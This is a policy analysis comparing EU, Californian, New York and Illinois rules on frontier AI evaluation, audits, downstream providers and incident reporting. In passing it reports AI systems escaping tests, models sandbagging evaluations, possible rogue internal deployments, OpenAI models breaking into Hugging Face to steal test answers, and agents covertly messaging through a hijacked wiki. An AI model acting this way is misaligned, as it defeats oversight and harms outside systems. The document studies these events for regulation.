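Under Article 55 of the AI Act, anyone who provides a model in the systemic-risk class must evaluate it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect their models against theft and tampering. These duties have applied since August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

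The Act leaves the method open, and most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign has to show that it meets Article 55 by other adequate means. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Under that chapter, a signatory must complete its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model belongs in the class, and at least two weeks before release. The framework must cover four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. For each, the signatory defines tiers of risk and decides which are acceptable, leaving a safety margin. It may go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds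 the risks acceptable.

By the time a model is released, the signatory normally gives the Commission's AI Office a model report that describes the evaluations and safeguards and justifies the decision to release it. The signatory must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless the model is similar to another already shown to be safe or the signatory searched early and found nobody qualified. Because qualified evaluators are scarce, the second exception could excuse many releases, and a company in a hurry has little reason to search hard.

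The Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office gets the detailed report and can act on it, but signatories have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

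### California and New York: a report to the public

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026 and relies more on public disclosure. A large frontier developer must publish its safety framework and follow it. Before or when it releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also summarise its assessments of the risks from using models internally and send these summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

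In this law and the two modelled on it, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

The law relies on outsiders reading what the company publishes and insiders reporting concerns; nobody in the state government approves the framework or the release. When he signed the law, the governor highlighted its whistleblower protection and civil penalty (Governor of California, 2025). An earlier version would also have required an annual independent audit, with the results going to the attorney general, according to *SB 813* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill.

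New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, it requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which receives the summaries on internal use. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says the office can make regulations, including further reporting and publication requirements. New York can therefore require more information without passing another law.

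New York gave up a more important provision during negotiations. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The 2026 amendments, as published in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the article containing that prohibition and replaced it with one whose stated purpose is more transparency. No state law now sets a safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

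State penalties are also much smaller than the EU's. A developer with $10 billion in revenue risks at most $1 million for a violation in California, or 0.01% of its revenue. In New York and Illinois, the maximum for repeat violations is $3 million, or 0.03%. The EU's maximum for a company of that size would be about 100 times the $3 million figure. A state penalty is probably most useful for the bad publicity it brings, since the fine is so small relative to revenue.

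### What an outsider can check

An outside reviewer could check three different things about the model that solved 12 of the 100 virus tasks.

The reviewer could check the company's statements against the test logs. If the transparency report gives a score of 12 and the logs also show 12, the statement is true.

The reviewer could check whether the company complied with its framework. The framework requires the company to limit access to vetted users only if a model scores 20 or higher, so the company was allowed to release this model to everyone. The reviewer would also confirm that the company ran the test before release and that the right manager signed the decision.

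The reviewer could instead check whether the model is safe, which takes much more work. The threshold of 20 may be too high. The testers may have given the model one attempt at each task when a patient attacker would make 50. The model may also have detected the test and performed below its ability. If a better test produced a score of 30, the model would be far more dangerous than the company thought, but the company's statements would still be accurate and it would still have followed its framework.

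A legal duty to follow one's own framework can also reward vague promises. A developer that promises to test "appropriately" is much harder to catch breaking its promise than one that promises to run a test with 100 named tasks. Under the Illinois law, a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could raise the threshold from 20 to 35 on 1 May, release a model that scored 30 on 5 May, and explain the change at the end of the month. An auditor who checked only compliance might be able to object only if the justification was poor.

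### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois House voted 110 to 0 for the bill (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported it.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. That is right, but the verification covers only part of SB 315. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the auditor checks compliance with Section 10, which contains the duties on the framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and truthful statements. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections. The auditor must also assess the company's internal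 controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority.

The auditor doesn't have to test any model or judge whether the thresholds are sensible, so a developer could pass with a weak framework that it follows carefully. But the audit can reveal problems that a reader of the company's website would miss, such as a test that staff skipped, a safety officer whom managers overruled, or a summary that leaves out the worst result.

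The company chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the findings, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. Those restrictions are reasonable for files that a foreign intelligence service would like to steal, but they make it harder for a second auditor or a court to reconstruct how the first auditor reached a conclusion.

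The attorney general can ask to see the report but gets it with the company's redactions. But another section exempts any unredacted audit report the state holds from public records requests, so legislators seem to have expected that the state might obtain one, perhaps during an investigation.

Finding auditors may be difficult because they must have experience employing or contracting with experts on frontier model safety. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects this requirement to limit the choice considerably at first, because financial auditors may lack the technical knowledge and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. Business groups opposing California's auditor bill called the AI audit industry "virtually non-existent". The industry has roughly a year and a half to develop between the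 Illinois law's passage and the first audits, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

Illinois requires developers to publish transparency reports from January 2027, when the rest of the law takes effect. Those reports must summarise assessments made under the developer's framework, but Illinois doesn't require a framework until January 2028. The developers covered almost certainly have one already because of California's law.

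### California regulates the auditors first

California took a different approach in September 2026. It passed two laws about who may check AI, without requiring any developer to be checked.

The first, AB 1405, regulates auditors who assess the internal controls that a company needs in order to comply with state law. Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must open a public register by January 2029, and after that nobody may sell or conduct such an audit without being on it. Registered auditors can't evaluate their own earlier work for the client. They can't assign anyone who had a material role in the matter under audit as the client's employee in the previous 12 months. They must keep the evidence for their findings for ten years, and the state can strike them off the register for violations. (Licensed accountants can mostly follow their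 own profession's rules instead.)

Under AB 1405, the auditor's report must describe the limits of the audit, including anything in its scope that the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in access. This is valuable because readers can see directly what the audit missed. The Illinois report must describe the auditor's methods and the information they reviewed, but readers may have to infer from that what the auditor never saw. Illinois developers have to publish a redacted copy of the report, though, while AB 1405 requires the auditor to give it only to the client.

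An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for a year after the audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor could therefore sign a favourable report and start discussing a job with the company a few days later.

The second law, SB 813, changed so much during its passage that descriptions from before September are unreliable. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that a 2025 version would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have given the developer a defence against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. A later draft reduced that defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. In 2026 the bill instead proposed a state commission to set safety standards. The July committee analysis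 describes a minimum compliance standard and an advanced safety standard, with the most capable auditors assessing systems against the advanced standard. Legislators then dropped the commission.

The law that the governor signed on 9 September requires the Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI. Nobody has to hire one, and designation is not a state endorsement of the systems they assess. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done under an identified standard is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

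Legislators also narrowed the definition of an audit. In an earlier draft of SB 813, an audit meant assessing whether a system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. In the final text, it means assessing the internal controls needed to comply with state law, even though the designated organisations must be experts in the risks of AI.

*Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) refers to California's "new audit requirements", but the two laws set requirements for auditors, and neither obliges a developer to have an audit. One advantage of regulating auditors first is that California has now dealt with much of business groups' objection that no rules governed auditors' competence or independence. But the register may open a year after the first Illinois audits begin, so the first auditors of frontier developers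 could start work before it can list them.

| Rules | Key date | Outside check required? | What the outsider checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Published July 2025 | Yes, for signatories, with exceptions | The model |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | Nothing, unless the developer invites someone |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | No | Nothing, unless the developer invites someone |
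| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from January 2028 | Yes, every year | Compliance with the framework and reporting duties |
| California SB 813 | Criteria due by January 2028 | No | Risks of a system, if someone asks |
| California AB 1405 | Register due by January 2029 | No | Internal controls, if someone asks |

### Six releases between audits

Suppose a developer releases a new model at the end of January and every two months after that, and an auditor arrives at the end of December. The developer has released six models since the last audit. The oldest has been in use for 11 months, the newest for one, and the average is six. If customers always move to the newest model, five of the six are out of date.

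If the audit takes two months and the company uses its full 30 days to publish the findings, the public reads about January's model at the end of the following March, 14 months after its release. By then the developer has released two more models. The delay could be longer, because the Illinois law requires developers to hire an auditor every year but sets no deadline for finishing the audit.

An annual audit may still find a fault that affects every release. If the company's procedure omits an important test, the auditor can notice it by examining any one of the six models. A fault that affects only one release is much easier to miss. If the auditor has time to examine two of the six in depth and chooses them at random, the chance of including that one is:

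2 ÷ 6 ≈ 33%

If staff skipped the test for three of the six, the chance that the sample includes at least one of those three rises to 80%. The law doesn't specify how many releases an auditor has to examine. A developer is most likely to skip tests when it is rushing a launch, perhaps because a rival has just released something better, so an auditor would do better to choose the most rushed releases than to sample at random.

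Auditing twice a year would halve the number of releases between audits to three, and their average age when audited to three months. It would also double the demand for auditors, of whom there are still very few. Alternatively, the full audit could stay annual, and the auditor could check a few essential facts before each release, such as whether the required tests are complete and who approved the result. These checks would take days rather than months, and they would be the only part of the auditing done before the public starts using the model.

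### Models at work before release

Most of these checks depend on a model's release, but a company's own staff usually start using the model earlier. The America First Policy Institute estimates that they start about two months earlier. With that lead, a developer that releases a new model every two months always has one unreleased model in internal use.

Internal use can be dangerous. The model may write the company's code, help train its successor, or have access to the security systems meant to contain it. For a study described in its *Progress Report* (2026), METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running on their own without humans knowing. METR was describing what the agents could have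 done, but a check at release would come too late to prevent a rogue deployment during internal use.

Illinois defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, except mainly for research or evaluation. Staff can therefore use a model for months before the company has to publish a transparency report on it. A recital of the EU AI Act says the duties for models don't apply to a model used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Signatories of the code promise to assess risks throughout development, but they mostly check their own work until release.

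The state laws reduce the gap by requiring frameworks to cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Frameworks must also explain how the company reviews its assessments before it uses a model extensively, and developers must send the periodic summaries on internal use to the state.

The summaries may arrive late, though. If staff start using a model on 5 January and the company releases it on 5 March, a quarterly summary sent on 31 March will describe a model the public already has. The developer can also propose a different schedule. The law requires a summary of "any assessment" of internal risk, so the official reading it relies on the company having made a good assessment. In Illinois, unlike in California and New York, the auditor can at least compare the summaries with the company's records, because the summaries are among the Section 10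 duties.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside reviewers can find weaknesses in a company's claims about risk when they examine the substance of those claims, as METR did with Anthropic. In May 2026, METR published its assessment of the section of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with the danger of AI automating AI research. METR didn't think the section adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR considered the results weak evidence because of the sample size, the wording and detail of the questions, and earlier research showing that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

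An Illinois compliance auditor could have read the same section and found no violation, because the company had made an assessment and published it. METR objected that the assessment's reasoning was poor.

A reviewer can still be limited by what the company withholds. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that Anthropic's report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal evaluations and monitoring. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report.

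In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. This time METR assessed the acceleration itself rather than the company's account of it.

A company has a believable reason to withhold evidence on this subject, since data on which uses of AI accelerate research would help a competitor. But the more AI speeds up research, the more dangerous the details become and the stronger the case for withholding them, so people who rely on public reports would learn least when they most needed to know. METR saw the evidence, so its estimate is better evidence than Anthropic's own statement would have been, but readers can't check how METR got from the data to "about twice as fast".

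The obvious remedy is to show the withheld evidence to a public authority that can keep it confidential. The EU's AI Office can demand documents from providers whose models are on the market, but Illinois lets developers redact even the copy they give the attorney general.

METR also needed Anthropic's permission. Anthropic's policy proposal of June 2026, which the California committee analysis quotes, would make such reviews compulsory. A developer would regularly engage an independent evaluator and give it access to its most capable models and the unredacted risk report. The evaluator would publish a judgement on the report's evidence, reasoning and redactions, and say whether it disagreed with the overall level of risk. It would generally be free to publish its concerns, as long as it kept confidential information secret. This would fill much of the gap that a compliance audit leaves,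 though a developer could still choose a lenient evaluator unless the state controlled who qualified.

### Should transparency come first?

John Bailey argues in a paper for the American Enterprise Institute that regulation should start with mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A list of required tests written into law in 2024 would probably include several that every leading model now passes or that no longer measure anything useful. A law that requires companies to publish their methods stays current as long as the companies keep those methods up to date.

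Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment, make a similar case for SB 53. They describe a dilemma in which governments that act early may lock in ineffective policies and those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to reduce the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own risk management, since they have most of the expertise, and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies get the power to verify what they claim. The Carnegie report treats the law as a first step and says California will need stronger evaluation and better information about incidents. (Two of the people who worked on it have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, as it discloses.)

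On 18 November 2026, the Governor of California announced recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) for the state to set baseline standards for all AI companies. The recommendations were written after consultation with four outside experts. Developers would have to undergo independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment. They would also need a verified way to shut a model down, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successor without human input.

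None of this is law. The governor's announcement justifies the proposal by citing dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. It also compares leaving regulation to the companies to letting a fox guard a henhouse.

Continuous oversight would address both timing problems. An evaluator present during training would see a model before staff began to rely on it, rather than reviewing six finished releases at the end of the year. The developer would also no longer set the threshold of 20 tasks. But the state would then have to choose a number, and nobody yet has a well-established method for doing that. The California Chamber of Commerce raised a related objection to the commission in the earlier SB 813, doubting that any seven people could have enough expertise to set standards for every industry that uses AI.

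The two positions overlap, because supporters of transparency also want verification, and the governor's plan depends on the evidence that transparency is supposed to produce. They disagree mainly over how long to wait. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, which is a short time to judge it. But the first compulsory audits in any US state are more than a year away, and a developer that releases a model every two months will release at least six before they start.

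California could also start with rules that don't depend on choosing the right score. It could require developers to give a qualified evaluator access to a model before using it extensively in-house, send the unredacted results to a state office, and announce changes to their frameworks before relying on them. These rules would produce better evidence for setting thresholds later, and they would be useful even if the first thresholds were wrong.

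### What Congress might change

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the California committee analysis, it would require large frontier developers to hire a federally licensed verification organisation twice a year. The organisation would check compliance, as in Illinois, but would also assess whether the developer's framework, monitoring and safeguards were adequate. Developers would have to give it timely access to staff and unredacted records. A federal centre would license and discipline these organisations, review their results, and refer problems to the US attorney general.

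The federal draft would be stricter than any of the state laws. A company could get a bad review for a weak framework even if it followed that framework perfectly, and there would be about three releases between audits instead of six. But Congress may pass something much weaker or nothing at all.

A federal law could also override the state laws. Wiley notes that New York's act is in tension with the Trump administration's efforts to replace a patchwork of state rules with one comprehensive federal law. If Congress overrode the state laws without requiring audits, the Illinois audit requirement could end before anyone had carried out an audit.

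To avoid duplication, Illinois's agency can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's requirements. A developer that follows the designated federal rules counts as complying with the state's to that extent. The federal rules qualify only if they require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. The voluntary testing arrangement under the June 2026 executive order doesn't appear to meet that condition, because the order doesn't require developers to have an audit.

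## After approval: downstream builders, modifications and incidents

Many companies that sell AI systems don't make the model inside them. A small firm can build a tool that ranks CVs by sending each application to a large developer's general-purpose model and turning the reply into a score. Under the EU AI Act, that firm is the provider of a high-risk system and must prove that the system meets the requirements. But the developer knows far more about the model and may be able to change it after the assessment.

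### What a model's developer owes the firms that build on it

Article 53 of the Act, in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, requires the developer of a general-purpose model to document in full how it trained and tested the model, and to give this document to authorities on request. The developer must also give firms that build on the model a shorter document that provides a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enables them to comply with the Act. This second requirement doesn't override protection for the developer's trade secrets.

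*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) points out that everything in the shorter document is also in the full one. The shorter document leaves out, for example, the detailed training method and the reasons for important design choices. The EU's voluntary code of practice adds a standard form for model documentation but largely keeps this division.

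A builder can try to get more from its suppliers by contract. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs. The AI Office may publish model terms for these agreements, but Punzi and colleagues found that it had not yet done so. A start-up negotiating with one of the largest AI developers will probably have to accept the developer's standard terms. The duty also covers developers of open models, although signing an agreement with everyone who downloads a model seems impractical.

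If a developer discloses too little, the builder can complain to the AI Office. A national authority has a stronger remedy if missing information about a model prevents it from finishing an investigation of a high-risk system. It can ask the AI Office for the information, and the Office must supply what the Office considers relevant within 30 days. The authority could therefore learn things about the model inside a CV ranker that the ranker's provider doesn't know.

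These rules favour companies that make both the model and the system, since they already have all the documentation. A smaller competitor has to do the same conformity assessment with less evidence.

### What a CV ranker's provider can't show

Punzi and colleagues worked with software developers and compliance staff at a bank to establish what evidence the provider of a recruitment system would need. They first agreed on terminology and a scenario, in which the provider uses an outside model without retraining or fine-tuning it. The model reads CVs and job descriptions, scores the candidates and produces a shortlist for a human recruiter. The group then turned Articles 9 to 15 and the Act's list of technical documentation into 94 checklist items and 488 questions, and compared the evidence these questions require with the information the model's developer has to disclose.

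Some questions are much harder to answer about a closed model, whose developer keeps its inner workings private, than about an open one. An example is which features of a candidate the provider assumes will predict job performance. The provider can delete details from CVs and see how the scores change with either kind of model, but it can analyse which features the model relies on internally only if the model is open.

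Another question is whether the provider can see the whole computation behind a score, including the parts that outside components perform. The provider of a ranker built on a closed model would presumably have to answer no. It would also struggle to answer questions about model updates outside its control and about tools to help a recruiter interpret a score properly.

Punzi and colleagues illustrated their questions with a simplified example and left tests with users for later research, so the study doesn't establish how many questions a real provider would fail to answer. They make a convincing case that some evidence will be missing, but not that this makes compliance impossible. A provider can still measure from the outside how often its ranker overlooks qualified candidates and whether it does so more often for some groups. But it can't fully explain the results or be sure they will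 hold after the model changes.

The gap also affects employers and applicants. Applicants can ask an employer to explain the AI's role in a decision that significantly affects them. The employer depends on the provider for much of that explanation, and the provider depends on the model's developer.

### When a customer becomes the provider

A company that buys an AI system can take on a provider's duties without meaning to. Under Article 25, this happens if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk. An employer that sets up a general chatbot to score job applicants could become a provider this way, and would then need to complete a conformity assessment.

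The original provider is no longer responsible for that particular system but must help the new provider. The July 2026 amendments specify that this help includes sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and technical access for testing. The original provider does not have to provide any of this if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

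An employer that ignored such a warning could therefore have all of a provider's duties but no right to the information needed to fulfil them. This is fair to the chatbot's maker, which can't prepare a file for every use a customer might invent. It does little to protect the applicants, because an employer that disregards the warning is unlikely to carry out a careful conformity assessment.

### When a change restarts the assessment

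A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if it alters the purpose for which the system was assessed, or if the initial assessment didn't foresee or plan for it and it affects the system's compliance with the requirements. This applies even if the modified system stays with its current user.

Redesigning the ranker's menus would not normally be a substantial modification, but using the ranker to choose employees for redundancy would. Retraining it on last year's applications is harder to judge. If the provider didn't plan for the retraining, it has to test the system to find out whether the change affects compliance and is therefore substantial. The provider may therefore do much of the work of a new assessment before it knows whether it needs one.

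The consequences also depend on who does the assessment. The provider of a CV ranker assesses its own product, so repeating the assessment mainly means new tests, paperwork and a signature. The maker of stroke-detection software has to go back to its notified body, pay a fee and perhaps wait months, so it has a much stronger reason to describe a change as minor.

### The compute rule for modified models

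The test is different for anyone who modifies a general-purpose model rather than a system built on one. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, they become the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original model has systemic risk and the modifier can't find out how much computation was used to train it, the cutoff is a third of the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations.

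The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train, and a third of that is 1.2 × 10^25. Suppose a recruitment company fine-tunes the model on a billion tokens of job applications:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^9 = 2.4 × 10^21

This is one five-thousandth of the computation that would make the company a model provider. Very few companies that adapt a large model will reach that threshold, so most won't have to document a model they have barely changed. But computation is a poor measure of what a modification does. Removing a model's safeguards can take very little training, and the compute rule would treat that the same way as training the model to write more politely.

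The rule for AI systems has no compute threshold, so the same fine-tuning could be a substantial modification of a system that ranks CVs, even though it is far too small to make whoever did it the provider of a new model.

### Approving a plan of changes

Requiring a new assessment after every improvement would discourage providers from making them, including those that make a system safer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with this by approving some future changes when it approves a medical device. In December 2022, Congress gave it explicit power to do so. In a "predetermined change control plan" submitted to the FDA, the manufacturer describes the changes, explains how it will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. It can later make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

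Suppose the plan for the stroke software lets the manufacturer retrain it every year. Each new version is tested on a set of scans that the manufacturer never uses for training, and it may miss no more than 6% of strokes overall and 7% on any type of scanner. If a new version misses 5% overall but 9% on portable scanners, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. The FDA doesn't have to examine the new version to decide this, because it has already approved the test and the limits.

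The EU AI Act has a similar rule for systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes that the provider defined at the initial assessment and recorded in the technical documentation don't count as substantial modifications. The rule mentions only these systems, but the Act's general definition of substantial modification also excludes planned changes unless they alter the system's purpose. A provider of a system that doesn't learn could reasonably argue that its planned updates don't count either.

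The United States and the EU differ mainly in who approves the plan. In the United States, a public agency examines it before the device goes on sale. In the EU, a notified body would examine the plan for the stroke software, but the provider of a CV ranker approves its own. That provider might be tempted to write that it will "improve accuracy from time to time", which would cover almost anything. Such a vague plan could let the provider argue that no new assessment was due after a change, although the changed system must still meet the requirements.

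### A remote update beneath an approved system

A builder can plan for its own changes more easily than for its supplier's. Suppose a provider assesses its CV ranker when the ranker relies on version 1 of a model hosted by the model's developer. Under the provider's technical documentation, the ranker may overlook no more than 10% of qualified candidates, overall and in each group. In April, the developer replaces version 1 with version 2 without notice. The provider then repeats its test on 2,000 qualified candidates.

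| Qualified candidates | Overlooked with version 1 | Overlooked with version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,800 with domestic qualifications | 144 (8%) | 108 (6%) |
| 200 with foreign qualifications | 18 (9%) | 28 (14%) |
| All 2,000 | 162 (8.1%) | 136 (6.8%) |

The update has made the ranker more accurate overall but pushed its error rate for people with foreign qualifications over the limit. A provider that checked only the overall rate would have seen an improvement. The result for the smaller group is uncertain, because 28 errors in 200 cases are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 20%. The provider could reasonably test more cases, but employers will keep using the ranker during that testing unless the provider suspends the service.

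If the limit reflects what the Act requires, this looks like a substantial modification, because the change affects compliance and the initial assessment didn't plan for it. This is so even though the ranker's provider hasn't changed any code. Suppose the provider tests once a month and the developer installs version 2 the day after a test. If 1,000 qualified candidates with foreign qualifications apply during that month, the ranker will miss about 140 of them instead of 90.

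The Act's definition of a substantial modification doesn't depend on who makes the change. The ranker's provider signed the declaration of conformity and has to keep it up to date. But on a literal reading of Article 25, a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, so the model's developer could become responsible for the ranker. A court would probably be reluctant to accept this, because the developer changed only its own model and may not know the ranker exists.

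A contract is a better solution. The developer could promise to keep version 1 available for a fixed period and to give notice before withdrawing it. The ranker's provider could then plan to switch only to a version that passes the tests in its documentation. Version 2 would fail, so the provider would stay with version 1 while it looked for a remedy. Punzi and colleagues also suggest having a fallback in case the outside model fails and monitoring the scores for unusual patterns. These measures won't help for long if the developer retires version 1 before the provider finds a replacement that passes.

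### Monitoring and incident reports

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so the provider has to write it before the system goes on sale. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep any logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must stop using it and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority.

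The provider must also report any "serious incident" to the authority. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They also include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so a CV-ranking system that unlawfully discriminates could cause one without injuring anyone.

Article 55, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, separately requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". act legal also notes that, according to the Commission, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The code of practice adds fixed deadlines. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that the EU and China were the only jurisdictions with mandatory incident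 reporting for general-purpose AI by July 2025. California's law followed in January 2026.

| Rules | Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Disruption of critical infrastructure, or an infringement that is widespread across the EU | 2 days |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Death | 10 days |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Other serious incidents | 15 days |
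| EU code of practice, largest models | Cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code of practice, largest models | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California, frontier models | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California, frontier models | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |

For high-risk systems, the 15-day reporting period can start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, even if the provider doesn't yet know about it. If an employer discovers that its ranking system discriminates and waits 12 days to tell the provider, the provider has three days left to report. The provider must report earlier if it establishes a likely link between the system and the harm, but it can send an incomplete report and add the details later.

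The provider must then investigate and correct the problem, and it must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could hide the cause. The provider may be unable to do this for a ranker that depends on a remote model, because the model's developer could replace the faulty version before anyone has examined it. The contract should therefore also require the developer to preserve old versions for investigations.

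The Commission has published draft guidance on these reports. Freshfields says the draft tries to align EU reporting with the OECD's framework. The guidance covers only reports about high-risk systems, not those from developers of the largest models.

### Two incidents involving OpenAI

Two incidents in 2026 exposed gaps in the rules for frontier models. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off some safeguards, and the models were not meant to have internet access. The models found a previously unknown software vulnerability, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test.

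Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that state law may not have required OpenAI to report this incident. California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident, and three of its four categories require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It isn't clear that the models deceived anyone, and even less clear that a break-in with limited damage showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

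Arnold and Llerena object that companies must investigate an incident to know whether it meets such conditions, although reporting is meant to produce that information. They would also require reports on events that are unexpected or reveal a security failure, even if nobody is harmed. This seems right for a duty that takes so little work, since current state laws require little more than the date and a short summary. A wider definition could leave officials with too many trivial reports, but they could narrow it later through regulations, which Arnold and Llerena also recommend.

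The EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model's release. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reported that lawmakers and legal experts were unsure how it applies when a model escapes from a closed test and attacks real systems. OpenAI informed the AI Office of the Hugging Face incident. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that OpenAI was required to report it, but that future incidents may fall outside the reporting duty.

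The other incident caused no measurable damage. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI's agents took over an abandoned German-language wiki in the spring. Over two months they wrote about 18,000 posts and used the site to pass messages to one another. OpenAI confirmed this in September and filed a report, but the Commission would not say when it received the report. None of the code's deadlines clearly applies when a model behaves in unintended ways but causes no harm.

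Outside researchers discovered the wiki, which OpenAI's monitoring had missed. A shorter reporting deadline wouldn't have helped, because a developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. Regulators could partly address this by accepting reports from outsiders and requiring the developer to respond to them.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have changed their risk assessments and security as a result. The newsletter also describes an open letter to EU leaders in which three civil society groups say that the EU must be able to verify such answers, because the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

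### Reclassifying a system that its provider called low-risk

Once the high-risk rules apply, market surveillance authorities can also correct a wrong classification. Article 80 covers systems whose provider claimed the exemption for limited roles. If an authority has sufficient reason to doubt the claim, it must evaluate the system against the conditions for the exemption and the Commission's guidelines. If it finds the system high-risk, it must order the provider to bring the system into compliance by a deadline. The provider faces a fine if it fails to do so or if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

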